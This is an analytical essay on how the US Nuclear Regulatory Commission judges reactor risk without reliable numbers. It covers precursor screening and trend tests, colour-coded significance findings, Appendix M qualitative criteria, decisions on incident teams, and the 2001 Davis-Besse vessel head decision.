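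The margin below the precursor threshold was much smaller at Grand Gulf. A relay wrongly stopped an emergency cooling pump during a test there in September 2024, and inspectors put the added risk at 8×10^-7. An estimate a quarter higher would have made the event a precursor. The calculation did include fires, but its list of hazards does not mention floods. The inspectors also gave credit for the operators' ability to restart the pump, and a less favourable assumption about the operators might have raised the result to the threshold.

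Changes in the models also affect the trend. Analysts have included earthquakes for all equipment faults since 2018 and high winds since 2020. They add up the risk from each hazard, so including another one can raise a score but not lower it. A fault that scored just under 10^-6 in 2016 might have scored just over it in 2021. This would raise the later counts even if the plants had not changed, so a flat trend from 2015 to 2024 could hide a small improvement.

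Idaho National Laboratory does not review security-related event reports, and the NRC does not analyse them as possible precursors. In 2024, inspectors issued a security finding above the lowest significance level at the Millstone plant. Hunter left it out because it had not raised the risk of core damage. The precursor count therefore measures accidents, and a weakness that a saboteur could exploit would appear in it only if it also showed up as an ordinary equipment fault.

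### Colours in place of numbers

Since 2006, the programme has often used inspection results instead of doing its own analysis. Inspectors assess faults that they attribute to poor performance by the operator, and rate the significance of each with a colour. The NRC's web page *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* gives the probability range for each colour.

| Colour | CCDP or ΔCDP |
|---|---|
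| Green | Below 10^-6 |
| White | 10^-6 to 10^-5 |
| Yellow | 10^-5 to 10^-4 |
| Red | 10^-4 or more |

The colour becomes the official precursor result, even if the inspectors calculated an exact figure. The programme is supposed to do its own analysis if the reactor tripped, the operator was not to blame, or the inspectors did not consider another fault that overlapped with the first. It doesn't always follow the first rule. For example, a reactor trip at South Texas 2 in May 2024 appears among the precursors as a White finding.

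Eight of the ten precursors in 2024 had a colour instead of a number. Seven were White, and the eighth, at Waterford, had only a preliminary result of "greater than Green". A White finding is certainly a precursor, so colours work well for counting precursors, but they work less well for adding up risk because the seven White findings could total anything from 7×10^-6 to 7×10^-5.

The bigger weakness is that an event gets a colour only if the NRC finds that the operator's performance was deficient. Inspectors had given a generator failure at the Sequoyah plant a preliminary result above Green, and the programme's report on 2023 counted it as a precursor at both reactors. The NRC then decided that the operator's performance had not been deficient, so the inspectors never completed a final risk evaluation. The programme did its own analysis and got 1×10^-5 for one reactor and 5×10^-6 for the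 other. If it had relied on inspection results alone, it would have dropped both precursors.

Inspections find events that the first screening can't, because that screening covers only the event reports operators file. The NRC counted five precursors in its original report on 2023, and operators had filed an event report for only one of them.

### What the trend tests can detect

The NRC counted 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024, the lowest ten-year total since the programme began. Each year it tests whether the rate is rising or falling. The test produces a p-value, the probability of seeing a trend at least as strong as the one in the data if the true rate had stayed the same. If the p-value is 0.05 or less, the NRC says there is a trend.

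| Group of precursors, 2015–2024 | p-value | NRC's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.6 | No trend |
| 10^-4 or more | 0.6 | No trend |
| 10^-5 or more | 0.3 | No trend |
| Initiating events | 0.1 | No trend |
| Equipment faults without an initiating event | 0.8 | No trend |
| Losses of outside power | 0.4 | No trend |
| Failures of emergency diesel generators | 0.2 | No trend |
| Boiling-water reactors | 0.05 | Falling |
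| Pressurized-water reactors | 0.2 | No trend |

Hunter concludes that operators are managing risk effectively and that NRC oversight still works. The tests are weaker evidence for this than they may seem, because they would miss a fairly large change. Suppose precursors occur independently and we compare the first five years with the last five. With 74 precursors in total, the split would have to be about 28 to 46, an increase of nearly two-thirds, before the difference reached the 0.05 level. The NRC tests yearly rates instead of two halves, but it uses the same 74 events.

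The one statistically significant result, a decline at boiling-water reactors, is also weak, because it could easily be due to chance. If there were no real trends and the nine tests were independent, there would be a 37% chance that at least one would reach the 0.05 level. The groups overlap, so this figure is only a rough guide.

The NRC also calculates an index that sums the risk from all precursors and averages it over the plants. It spreads the risk of a long-lasting fault over the time the fault existed. The index showed no trend either (p = 0.7). Two of the 74 precursors, both losses of outside power, account for about 65% of the summed risk. On average, each of these two carried about 67 times as much risk as each of the other 72.

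A missing event can therefore affect the sum far more than the count. If the programme had overlooked one more event as serious as the average of those two, adding it would raise the count from 74 to 75, a little over 1%, but would raise the summed risk by about a third. Because there are so few serious events, the index depends heavily on whether analysts found and scored every one.

### How twelve events change a trend

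The volumes on 1994 and 1998 each list nine scored precursors, so the trend between those years is flat. Adding the impractical events, twelve in 1994 and apparently none in 1998, gives totals of 21 and 9, a fall of 57%.

Nobody knows how many of the twelve were really precursors, so the correct total for 1994 could lie anywhere from 9 to 21.

| Of the twelve, true precursors | Total for 1994 | Total for 1998 | Change |
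|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 9 | None |
| Six | 15 | 9 | −40% |
| All twelve | 21 | 9 | −57% |

The choice also affects whether the fall is statistically significant. If about the same number of reactors were running in both years, a fall from 21 to 9 has a p-value of roughly 0.04, and a fall from 15 to 9 has a p-value of about 0.3. The NRC would call only the first a trend. The two calculations differ only in how they treat the unscored events.

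Reactors may not have become much safer between 1994 and 1998. If reviewers in 1998 dropped difficult events at the first step instead of listing them, the true total for that year was also above 9. If they dropped as many real precursors as the 1994 analysts listed, the trend line would be flat again.

The NRC warns that changes in the programme could have influenced the counts. It used simplified calculations until 1992, which may have overstated the risk of some events. The screening criteria of the 1970s and 1980s usually left out the failure of a single train if a backup remained. Later experience showed that the risk from such a failure could exceed 10^-6, so the early counts are probably too low. The NRC still finds a clear decline from 1969 to 2023, and undercounting in the early years would make the real decline steeper. It advises readers to treat precursor data as only one source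 of evidence about safety trends.

The programme may also have changed how it counts precursors. The nine precursors of 1994 occurred at 11 reactors. The programme now counts a shared fault once for each reactor, as it did at Susquehanna, so the 1994 total would probably be 11 under today's rule, before adding the impractical events.

### The chance of missing an important event

The scored events give only a rough idea of whether any of the twelve unscored events was serious. In the decade to 2024, two of the 74 precursors (2.7%) scored 10^-4 or more. If each of the twelve had the same chance of being important, the chance that at least one was would be 1 − (72/74)^12, or 28%.

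The 28% figure assumes that the unscored events resemble the scored ones, but they may not. The 74 scored events had all passed the 10^-6 threshold, while some of the twelve, such as the backward valves at Dresden, were probably harmless, which would make 28% too high. Others of the twelve, such as the fire hazard at Zion, could have disabled several safeguards at once. A group with many such events could contain a larger share of important ones than usual, which would make 28% too low.

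The two important precursors were also unlike most of the twelve. Both were actual losses of outside power, which the models cover well, while the twelve were mostly defects that staff found before anything else went wrong.

Even without these doubts, two events are too few to estimate the share reliably. A standard 95% confidence interval for 2 out of 74 runs from about 0.3% to 9%. With those limits in the same formula, the chance of at least one important event among the twelve ranges from about 4% to 70%.

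The result depends even more on the comparison group. At least two of the nine precursors in 1994 scored 10^-4 or more: the leak at Wolf Creek and the faulty valves and breaker at Haddam Neck. At that share, the chance that at least one of the twelve unscored events was important rises to 95%. The 1994 figures come from the same year and the same analysts as the unscored events, which is a reason to use them, but nine events are a very small sample. The calculation can't establish whether the programme missed an important event in 1994, but it does make it hard to defend the claim that it probably didn't.

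### Whether new kinds of failure have appeared

Hunter writes that the programme has identified no new failure modes or mechanisms, and that the likelihood and effects of accident sequences have not changed. The first claim is probably true of the events that analysts examined closely. It is less well supported as a claim about the plants, because the screening favours known failures. Four of the five criteria refer to listed complications, accident starters or systems, or to an operator's own calculation, and only the fifth, the reviewers' experience, allows for new kinds of failure.

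The short fault at Hatch 2 shows how the time limit can screen out an unusual mechanism. An electronic card failed in one of the systems that supply water to the reactor at high pressure, and electrical noise from the card closed a valve in another, shutting that system off. The first system still worked, the second was back the same day, and the added risk was surely small. But precursor studies should include a link between two systems that can stand in for each other, however long the fault lasts. The time limit is a sensible way to judge how dangerous this occurrence was, but a poor way to judge what the same link could do at another plant or on another day.

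An unfamiliar fault can also look like a familiar one at first. An emergency generator at the D.C. Cook plant failed to reach the right speed in a test in May 2024, and staff blamed corroded connections. It failed again in July, and they traced both failures to a faulty digital control unit. If the second test had gone well, the records would still list corrosion as the cause of the May failure.

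The second half of Hunter's statement is harder to accept for diesel generators. The programme counted 16 precursors from generator failures in the three years to 2024, which ties with 1990–1992 for the most in its history. At least six of the ten precursors in 2024 involved a generator or its ventilation. Hunter points out the increase himself, but it does not count as a trend because its p-value over ten years is 0.2. The increase could be chance, or a real deterioration that a ten-year test is slow to detect.

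Generator problems continued after 2024. The American Nuclear Society's *2025 annual assessments out for U.S. reactors* (2026) reports that Hope Creek 1 was under additional NRC oversight because its staff had not properly identified and corrected water getting into a generator's lubricating oil. In August 2025, the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Use of Operating Experience* found that the NRC used past experience effectively when inspecting generators, but could update its guidance and assess its wider programme for learning from experience.

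This attention is useful even if the failures are not new, because a familiar failure that happens more often can add as much risk as a new one. The claim about failure modes does not rule out familiar failures becoming more frequent.

### The case for leaving events out

The main argument for screening is that it saves skilled people's time. In 2016, 63 event reports passed the first screening, and analysts ruled out 52 of them as precursors without a detailed analysis. In their assessment, NRC staff took this as a sign that the first screening might be letting too many reports through. Five or six analysts shared the work at the time, and the programme completed about 8 to 12 detailed evaluations a year, so an elaborate study of one doubtful event could easily have displaced several others.

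The programme also had to be justified, because the review team of March 2017 had recommended ending it. Two deputy office directors disagreed because they thought it helped the NRC understand complex events and check whether its regulation was working, but they acknowledged that other parts of the agency had not used the programme's findings to make decisions. Using inspection results had already saved the work of about three full-time staff, and further savings were easier to defend than a request for more analysts.

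Better models strengthen this case, since a bounding analysis with a detailed plant model takes little time. Hunter's appendix is more open than a bare count because it explains the decision on each of the 16 reports that analysts dropped in 2024, so an outside engineer can disagree with any of those decisions.

The savings are harder to defend when a report is dropped at the first screening. In *Independent Review of NUREG/CR-2497*, Basin, Erdmann and colleagues (1983) found the first precursor study's screening method reasonable. They worked for Science Applications, the company that had done much of the study under contract. They noted that the method relied on subjective measures of significance and that other methods would probably select different events. They did not think it was worth searching for a perfect method, because the event reports were incomplete and kept changing.

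Instead, Basin and colleagues suggested sending all 529 events that had passed the study's initial screening to every plant for review, including the 360 that the analysts later rejected. An event that was harmless at one plant might be serious at another with a different design. They expected this to take less work than it might seem, since many events would not apply to a given plant.

The NRC has moved a small way in this direction. Since 2024 it has sent every preliminary precursor analysis to the plant concerned for a 30-day review. Before that, it sent only those with a score of 10^-4 or more. Events that analysts drop do not get this review. There were only 16 of them in 2024, so sending them to other plants would have given those plants little extra to read. This would still have missed anything that Idaho's reviewers had rejected among the other 141, and engineers who found a possible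 match at their own plant would have faced the same difficult calculation as the NRC.

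## Reactor findings and fresh incidents judged without a reliable number

The precursor programme can wait for an engineering study or build a new model, because no immediate decision depends on its score. Two other NRC decisions have deadlines. When inspectors find a fault, the agency must decide how serious it was, which affects how closely it will supervise the plant. When something goes wrong at a reactor, the agency must decide within days whether to send investigators and what kind of team. Both decisions normally draw on a risk estimate, but the NRC has written procedures for making them without a reliable one.

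### What the colours mean

The precursor programme's colours come from the Significance Determination Process, which the NRC introduced in 2000 to rate faults caused by an operator's poor performance. If a safety pump fails because the operator never wrote an adequate maintenance procedure, the finding concerns the procedure, not the pump, according to the NRC's *Significance Determination Process* (2026). Deficiencies that inspectors judge minor get no colour. The NRC may deal with dangerous faults outside the process by making new rules or requiring changes to plants.

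The NRC gives every finding above minor one of four colours. Where it can calculate the risk, it uses two measures. The increase in core damage frequency (ΔCDF) is the rise in the expected number of core damage accidents per year. The increase in large early release frequency (ΔLERF) is the corresponding rise for accidents that soon release a lot of radioactive material, and its colour limits are a tenth of those for ΔCDF.

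| Colour | ΔCDF per year | ΔLERF per year | Meaning in words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | Up to 10^-6 | Up to 10^-7 | Safety objectives fully met |
| White | 10^-6 to 10^-5 | 10^-7 to 10^-6 | Objectives met, minimal loss of safety margin |
| Yellow | 10^-5 to 10^-4 | 10^-6 to 10^-5 | Objectives met, significant loss of safety margin |
| Red | Above 10^-4 | Above 10^-5 | Possibly an unacceptable loss of safety margin |

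In the invented plant, pumps that stayed broken for six months would add about 2×10^-4 and get a Red finding, while pumps broken for half a day would get a Green one. The written descriptions of each color matter when there is no number, and they leave a lot to judgment. For example, the choice between White and Yellow depends on whether someone calls the loss of margin "minimal" or "significant".

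An inspector makes the first rating. If the finding is not clearly Green, a review board checks that NRC staff agree on what the operator did wrong, and a Significance and Enforcement Review Panel then chooses a preliminary colour. A Green rating from the panel is final. If the panel chooses anything higher, the operator can respond in writing or at a public conference before the final decision, and can appeal afterwards. The NRC aims to finish within 255 days of identifying the finding. If the operator cannot supply missing information in a reasonable time, the panel decides with the information it has.

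### Appendix M: when the usual tools do not fit

Inspection Manual Chapter 0609, which governs the process, has separate appendices for fires, shutdown operations, steam generator tubes and other subjects. Appendix M, *Significance Determination Process Using Qualitative Criteria*, covers findings that the others cannot handle. The NRC first issued it in December 2006. Under the October 2024 edition, staff may use it if another appendix directs them to it, or if they conclude that no other appendix fits, for example because the readily available information would not support a reliable and efficient evaluation. In the second case, the review panel must first agree to its use at a planning meeting. Typical candidates are very complex findings and those involving physical processes that analysts do not yet know how to model.

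If another appendix gives a colour that seems too high or too low, staff are not allowed to switch to Appendix M. They must keep the colour and ask for an exception to the usual supervisory response. This makes it harder to pick whichever procedure gives the preferred answer.

The word "efficient" allows more discretion. The 2012 edition of the NRC's *Significance Determination Process Using Qualitative Criteria* covered findings for which the usual methods could not give a reasonable estimate within the target time of 90 days or less. The 2024 edition drops that figure but still accepts excessive time as a reason to use qualitative criteria. A finding can therefore qualify even if several more months of work would have produced a reasonable estimate.

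Staff begin with a quick, conservative estimate to see which colours they can rule out. They give the crew little or no credit for repairs and use cautious standard values for human error. For the cracked pump shaft in the invented plant, they would assume the pumps would have failed. If the crack could be six months old, the estimate is 2×10^-4 and they can't rule out any colour. If a test one month earlier had shown a sound shaft, the estimate falls to about 3×10^-5, which rules out Red. If the crack was at most half a day old, the finding is Green and the evaluation ends.

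This estimate is less strict than a full bounding analysis. In 2019, the NRC clarified that staff need not choose the worst possible value for every input. That avoids the exaggerated results that had discouraged ASP analysts from bounding their impractical events, but it also means the true risk could be higher than the estimate.

If the finding could still be above Green, staff record which assumptions most influence the result, what information is missing and, where practical, how sensitive the result is to those assumptions. They then assess the finding against seven criteria.

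### The seven criteria applied to Waterford 3

The fouled heat exchangers at Waterford 3 in 1994 are a good test case for Appendix M, because the repair destroyed the evidence needed for a calculation. The NRC never gave the event a colour because the colour system did not exist yet, so the test is hypothetical. In it, inspectors conclude that the operator should have detected the fouling earlier.

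| Criterion | What staff consider | Waterford 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Defence in depth | Whether enough independent safeguards remained | The same kind of fouling affected both heat exchangers |
| Safety margin | Whether the equipment still had capacity to spare | Water from the tested exchanger would have been 2.2°F (1.2°C) above its limit |
| Extent of condition | How much equipment the problem could affect | At least two heat exchangers |
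| Degree of degradation | How badly the problem impaired the equipment | Estimated for one exchanger, unknown for the other |
| Exposure time | How long the problem lasted | Unknown, since fouling builds up gradually |
| Recovery actions | Whether established procedures could have made up for the fault | Unknown |
| Additional circumstances | Anything else clearly linked to safety | Staff cleaned the second exchanger before testing it |

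Defence in depth has the most detailed guidance. Staff consider whether there is still a reasonable balance between preventing disturbances, preventing core damage, containing radioactive material and planning for emergencies. They also ask whether the plant had come to depend too much on procedures and people instead of equipment. They then consider the independence of backup systems, failures with a common cause, the physical barriers around the fuel, protection against human error, and the plant's design criteria. At Waterford, the main concern would be a common cause, because the same growth could clog both a heat exchanger and its backup.

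The NRC lets staff take additional circumstances into account only if they are clearly connected to the finding's safety significance, and asks staff to consider whether other decision-makers would raise the same point. The early cleaning made the danger harder to measure but did not increase it, so it should not count against the operator when staff decide the finding's colour.

Staff would also have to avoid counting the same fact twice, because an ordinary risk calculation already includes a fault's duration, its severity and the chance of recovery. If the initial estimate was based on both exchangers having been fouled for a year, the long exposure would not be a separate reason to choose a higher colour.

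The procedure has no formula for combining the criteria. White would probably be the easiest colour to defend, because the measured shortfall was small but affected equipment that should have been independent. Green would require some evidence that the safety equipment could run on slightly warmer water, and Yellow a reason to think that the second exchanger was much worse than the first.

At a conference, the operator would probably argue for Green and might bring an engineering study like the one used to show that the air pocket at Dresden was acceptable. Such a study could show that the tested exchanger had been good enough, but not what condition the second one was in. The panel would then have to decide whether the missing measurement should count against the operator. If it required proof of serious fouling, the operator would benefit from having cleaned the exchanger before testing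 it, but if it assumed the worst, it might penalise a plant for a sensible repair. Appendix M does not settle this, so two careful panels could assign different colours on the same evidence.

### How large a team to send after an incident

Management Directive 8.3, which the NRC (2023) revised in May 2023, provides for three kinds of team. Special and augmented inspection teams consist of experts from the NRC's regional office, with help from headquarters, other regions or contractors if needed. Their members may have inspected the plant before.

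An incident investigation team is more independent. A senior manager leads it, and as far as possible its members should have had no significant part in licensing or inspecting the plant. It reports directly to the NRC's executive director for operations and normally has 45 days to deliver its final report. It must consider whether the agency's own actions before and during the event were timely and adequate.

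The decision starts with deterministic criteria, which are yes-or-no tests that need no probability. Staff ask, for example, whether:

- the plant operated outside the conditions it was designed for;
- a safety function failed, or several systems failed during a real event;
- systems affected each other in a significant and unexpected way;
- similar equipment had failed repeatedly;
- other plants might have the same problem.

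If the answer to any of the screening questions is "yes", an analyst estimates the risk, usually as a CCDP. The questions save analysts from assessing events that are well understood and low in risk. *Reactive Inspection Decision Basis for Power Reactors* (2023), the NRC manual chapter that implements the directive, also lists events, including uncomplicated reactor trips and isolated failures in routine tests, that generally need no evaluation unless something made them worse.

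The recommended response then depends on the estimate. Below 10^-6, no additional inspection is recommended. As the estimate rises, the recommendation becomes a special inspection, then an augmented team, then an incident investigation team. The ranges overlap so that managers can choose between neighbouring options according to how uncertain the estimate is and which deterministic criteria the event met. Analysts are supposed to tell managers which accident paths dominate the estimate, how confident they are in the failure rates, and how far the least certain factors could change the result.

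The regional administrator can order a special inspection on their own authority. If the risk estimate is 10^-5 or more, the region must contact headquarters. The administrator consults two headquarters directors when the choice is between a special inspection and an augmented team. The executive director decides whether an event needs an incident investigation team.

The NRC applies the same thresholds to faults found before any accident sequence began, although it acknowledges that CCDP means something different for them. For the six-month-old crack in the invented plant, the estimate ranges from zero to 2×10^-4. At zero, the NRC would send no team, but 2×10^-4 is high enough to involve headquarters. A special inspection would be a reasonable first step, because the inspectors could find out how bad the crack was.

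### When there is no usable early estimate

The NRC tells staff to rely on the deterministic criteria and their current understanding of the event and its causes when weak models or uncertain assumptions make the risk hard to quantify. The manual chapter also has a second set of criteria that need no risk estimate. Staff should consider a special inspection if serious operating deficiencies put the plant in an unanalysed condition whose risk the available methods cannot reasonably estimate. They should consider an incident investigation team, the most independent response, if the circumstances are sufficiently complex, unique or "not well enough understood".

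Under these criteria, a lack of understanding is a reason to investigate, whereas in the ASP volumes of the 1990s it was a reason to put the event in an appendix without a score. This difference makes sense because investigators can collect the missing facts, and if the event turns out to be harmless, the main loss is staff time. A colour comes at the end of the process and has consequences for the operator, so treating every uncertain finding as serious would do more harm than an unnecessary investigation.

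However, managers only have to consider sending a team and can decide against it. They generally have seven days after the event to record the decision and its basis. If they don't send a team, staff should complete the forms for both sets of criteria, which gives later readers a record to check.

### Consistency and pressure

The best argument for judgement is that difficult cases get a decision. A panel using Appendix M has to choose a colour, so the finding cannot disappear from the record for lack of a number. Numerical scores depend on judgement too, as the assumptions about operators at Wolf Creek and Grand Gulf showed. But a critic can change an assumption in a calculation and see how the result changes. A written opinion that enough defence in depth remained is harder to test in this way.

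The NRC wants outcomes that others can examine and repeat, and it asks inspectors, risk analysts and engineers to help weigh the criteria. It once drafted a more structured approach in its *Technical Basis for Non-Quantitative Significance Determination Process (SDP) Using Integrated Risk-Informed Decision-Making*. The 2024 edition of Appendix M mentions a method for combining different kinds of evidence, but only as an example. If the result is above Green, staff must fill in a table with reasons under each criterion. For a Green result, which is more lenient, they only have to describe the methods and results in the inspection report.

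Operators can also try to get a colour lowered. A preliminary Green is final, but an operator given a preliminary White can argue for Green and then appeal. Operators have an incentive to do so because any colour above Green brings extra inspections. According to Power Magazine, the Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry body, has urged the NRC to reduce the "unproductive impacts" of White findings and to stop issuing press releases about them. None of this shows that panels yield to pressure from operators. The conferences are normally public, and an operator may have facts that the NRC lacks, as at Dresden.

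Pressure can also increase the scrutiny an incident gets. The NRC lists public interest among the factors that managers may consider in decisions about incident teams, and some events qualify for a special inspection because staff expect "significant, heightened public or government concern". A frightening but harmless event could therefore get more attention than an obscure fault that came closer to an accident.

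### Changes in 2025 and 2026

The NRC has reissued both procedures since 2024. The current chapter on incident teams dates from 28 May 2025 and the current Appendix M from 30 April 2026, according to the July contents list for the inspection manual (NRC, 2026). The April revisions changed the threshold between minor deficiencies and Green findings. The NRC states that this did not affect how it evaluates findings that may be above Green, so the main steps of Appendix M are probably unchanged.

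Other changes affect which difficult cases reach a panel. Inspectors can drop an issue if it is unclear whether the operator broke a requirement, if finding out would take a lot of work, and if they expect the safety significance to be very low. This option originally covered doubts about what a plant's licence required. According to the NRC's *Semiannual Status Report on the Licensing Activities and Regulatory Duties*, the agency extended it in May 2025 to doubts about whether the operator met a regulatory requirement. Inspectors cannot use it for an issue that would go to Appendix M, so difficult cases should not be dropped this way if someone recognises them as difficult.

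In January 2026, the commissioners also decided that a White finding would no longer count in the Action Matrix, the table that determines how closely the NRC supervises a plant, if the operator identified it (Safford, 2026, *Staff Requirements*). Inspectors still follow up such findings. *Change Notice 26-022* (NRC, 2026) brought the change into effect in the manual on 14 May. The change rewards operators for finding their own faults and gives them less reason to contest a White rating. But a White finding under Appendix M can represent a very uncertain risk, and it no longer leads to closer supervision of the plant as a whole if the operator found the fault.

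*Staff Requirements* (Herrera, 2026) records a further vote on 25 March that approved new criteria for minor deficiencies and a smaller programme of routine inspections. The NRC moved the criteria into the Significance Determination Process to reduce subjectivity and make outcomes more consistent. Both reforms followed a 2024 law that required the agency to review its oversight. A presidential order also told it to reduce "unnecessary burdens" and respond to "credible risks". Under that wording, the agency could be less likely to respond to an event without a probability, because it is harder to show that the risk is credible.

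The changes, together with savings made in 2025 and others proposed for security, cut routine inspection hours by 38%, according to the NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026). The agency justifies the cut with long-term evidence that reactors' performance has improved since 2000. With fewer hours, inspectors may miss faults that operators don't report, and they can't use Appendix M to assess a fault that nobody has found.

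## Davis-Besse: a decision taken before the damage could be measured

Colours and inspection teams are used for faults that have already been found. In autumn 2001, the NRC had to decide what to do about a fault it only suspected. It believed that part of the reactor at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio was probably cracked and leaking, but nobody could check without shutting the plant down, and the operator wanted to keep running until spring. A stuck valve at the same plant in 1977 had foreshadowed the accident at Three Mile Island.

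### Cracked nozzles at similar reactors

The core at Davis-Besse sits in a steel vessel full of hot water under high pressure. The vessel's lid, called the head, was 18 feet (5.5 m) across and six inches (15 cm) thick. Sixty-nine tubes called nozzles passed through it, most of them for the control rods that slow or stop the nuclear reaction. A hole in the head would let the cooling water escape.

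The General Accounting Office (GAO, now the Government Accountability Office), which audits federal agencies for Congress, later reviewed the case. According to its report *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), the NRC had long known that the nickel alloy in these nozzles could crack. The NRC did not treat the cracks as urgent because they grew slowly and ran along the nozzle, so water might leak but the nozzle would stay in place. A circumferential crack, which runs around the nozzle, is more dangerous because the nozzle can snap off.

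In spring 2001, inspections at the Oconee plant in South Carolina revealed large circumferential cracks in several nozzles. The NRC and the industry then ranked the 69 US reactors of this general type by their similarity to Oconee in operating time and temperature. Five reactors had known cracks, and seven more, including Davis-Besse, were highly susceptible.

In August 2001, the NRC asked the operators of these reactors for their plans to inspect the nozzles by 31 December. An operator that did not intend to meet the date could explain why its reactor would remain safe until a later inspection. Among the highly susceptible reactors, only Davis-Besse and D.C. Cook 2 had no plan to inspect by the end of the year. FirstEnergy, which ran Davis-Besse, proposed to inspect in April 2002, after the reactor's scheduled shutdown for refuelling on 31 March.

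### The draft shutdown order

The NRC had strong indirect evidence of a leak. All six other reactors from the same manufacturer had cracked nozzles and leaks, and three had circumferential cracks. FirstEnergy had not recently inspected all of its nozzles, and one of its managers agreed that cracks and leakage were likely.

The plant's operating rules allowed no leakage through the vessel head, so a confirmed leak would have justified a shutdown. The NRC decided that it needed direct proof of a leak and that evidence from other plants was not enough. GAO called this a Catch-22, since the only way to get the proof was to shut the plant down and look. The NRC had ordered an operating plant to close only once, in 1987, after finding control room staff asleep at Peach Bottom.

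NRC staff therefore drafted an order on a different ground, that a potentially hazardous condition might exist. They had no guidance for such an order, so they borrowed the guidance for changes to a plant's licence. It has five principles: whether the plant would

- continue to meet the inspection requirements;
- keep enough defence in depth;
- keep enough safety margin;
- have little increase in the likelihood of core damage;
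- monitor the condition of the head and nozzles.

In mid-September, the staff concluded that Davis-Besse met the first principle and failed the other four. The required inspections did not involve removing the insulation above the head, so a plant could comply without anyone seeing every nozzle. The guidance did not cover how to weigh the principles or what to do if a plant failed some of them.

The order would have closed the plant by the end of December. FirstEnergy kept arguing for a later date, and the two sides settled on mid-February 2002, about six weeks after the NRC's date and six weeks before the one FirstEnergy had proposed. The NRC took a year to send FirstEnergy a written explanation, and GAO could not tell from it whether, or how, the plant had come to meet the four principles it had failed.

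### The estimate behind the decision

Some NRC officials told GAO that the agency based its decision partly on a PRA calculation, from which it had concluded that the risk of an accident during the extra weeks was relatively low.

GAO asked three professors of nuclear engineering to examine the calculation. They found that the NRC had not analysed the calculation's uncertainty, and thought this would have been large enough to make the estimate "of questionable value". GAO also concluded that the NRC had underestimated the risk. Even taken at face value, the estimate was a weak argument for delay, because it was above the level of risk that the agency generally accepts.

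The concern in 2001 was that a nozzle would break. Nobody knew whether any nozzle at Davis-Besse had a circumferential crack, how long the suspected leaks had lasted, or what the leaking water was doing to the steel around the nozzles. The water contained boric acid, which helps control the nuclear reaction. Escaping water usually flashes to steam and leaves dry crystals that do not corrode the steel, but if it stays liquid it can corrode carbon steel quickly. A 1987 industry study found rates of up to four inches (10 cm) a year at the temperatures on a vessel head.

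The NRC had known about this kind of corrosion since at least 1979, but did not fully understand when the acid would stay liquid. Officials who had overseen Davis-Besse told GAO that the vessel head was "not on the radar screen" as a source of leakage.

The NRC's *Final Precursor Analysis* (2005) includes a later calculation for the six extra weeks of operation, which its analysts considered comparable to the decision to let the plant run. It covers only nozzle ejection and assumes that the emergency cooling equipment worked normally. The analysts put the chance of ejection at about 0.01 per year and the resulting ΔCDP at 5×10^-5 for a full year, or about 6×10^-6 for six weeks. The NRC did not use this estimate in 2001, but it gives an idea of how modest the danger looks if nozzle ejection is the only concern.

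### What the inspection found

Nuclear Engineering International's *Cracked nozzles lead to corrosion* reports that the shutdown began on 16 February 2002 and that FirstEnergy told the NRC about three cracked nozzles on 27 February. The cracks ran lengthways and had leaked. One nozzle also had the beginnings of a circumferential crack.

During repairs, another of the leaking nozzles came loose. FirstEnergy removed about 900 pounds (410 kg) of boric acid from the head, and on 7 March it found a cavity the size of a pineapple. The acid had eaten through the carbon steel. Only a stainless steel lining three-sixteenths of an inch (5 mm) thick still held back the water over an area of about 16.5 square inches (106 cm²). The lining was not designed to hold pressure, and it had bulged slightly and showed signs of cracking.

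FirstEnergy concluded that the nozzle had most probably been leaking for six to eight years. It estimated the leak at 0.025 gallons (0.1 litres) a minute, a fortieth of the limit for leakage from unidentified sources. The plant's routine measurements were too imprecise to reveal such a small leak.

FirstEnergy found two more faults while the plant was shut. In September 2002, it determined that loose paint and other debris could block the sump that feeds the emergency pumps. In October, it found that the bearings in the high-pressure injection pumps could fail if the water from the sump carried debris. Both problems dated from the plant's construction.

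### Official criticism and the NRC's reply

The NRC's Inspector General investigated the agency twice. The December 2002 report covered how the NRC regulated Davis-Besse in relation to the damaged head, and the October 2003 report covered the agency's oversight of leakage and corrosion during the April 2000 refuelling shutdown. GAO drew on both reports in its own review.

GAO found that the NRC should have identified the corrosion earlier. NRC inspectors knew about boric acid on the reactor vessel head and about air monitors clogged with the same material, but they did not recognise what these signs could mean and did not fully report them to colleagues who might have recognised it. The NRC also rated FirstEnergy a good performer, so it carried out fewer inspections and asked fewer questions.

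FirstEnergy had also misread the evidence. Nuclear Engineering International reports that the company blamed the acid it saw in 1998 on a leaking flange. A spokesman later called this an error, though he said some of the leakage probably did come from the flange. The company may have overlooked the second leak more easily because the familiar explanation was partly true.

NRC (2004) objected that a draft of GAO's report did not give a balanced account of the regulator's actions. It argued that it has to rely heavily on operators for complete and accurate information, and that it already had enough guidance for shutdown decisions. It also rejected GAO's proposal to look for early signs of declining safety in how operators ran their plants, because it thought this would involve the regulator in management.

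Lack of information is a fair defence of the NRC's conduct before 2001, when it had little reason to doubt FirstEnergy's explanation. It is a less persuasive defence of the shutdown decision, because by then the NRC believed the plant was probably leaking and had the power to require the inspection it lacked.

GAO said that missing guidance and poor records prevented it from judging whether the decision was reasonable. But the choice of evidence clearly favoured the operator. The lack of an inspection at Davis-Besse became a reason not to order one, whereas the hypothetical panel at Waterford had to decide whether a missing measurement should count against the plant.

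Other countries had dealt with the same uncertainty by taking precautions. According to GAO, France required extensive nozzle inspections at every refuelling, with the insulation removed. Japan replaced the vessel heads it considered most susceptible, although nobody had yet found cracks in them. Neither policy required an estimate of when a particular nozzle would fail, but both cost money at plants that might have been sound.

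### How analysts scored a rupture that had not happened

Inspection alone could not show how close the head had come to bursting. To determine this in the later ASP analysis, the NRC relied on work by Oak Ridge National Laboratory, which treated the size of the cavity as uncertain even though engineers had by then measured it.

The method had four steps:

1. Experts gave a range of probabilities for the size of the cavity a year before its discovery and for the time since the damage began.
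2. Analysts combined these with ranges for how fast the cracks and the cavity could grow.
3. A computer simulation drew many combinations from these ranges, each giving a possible state of the head in February 2002.
4. Analysts compared each state with the strength of the metal to see whether the head would have ruptured and how large the break would have been.

In the best estimate, the head ruptured in about 20% of cases. About 17% of all cases ended in a small break, 0.5% in a medium one and 2.6% in a large one. The analysts then added the chance of an ejected nozzle, which raised the total for medium breaks to about 1.5%.

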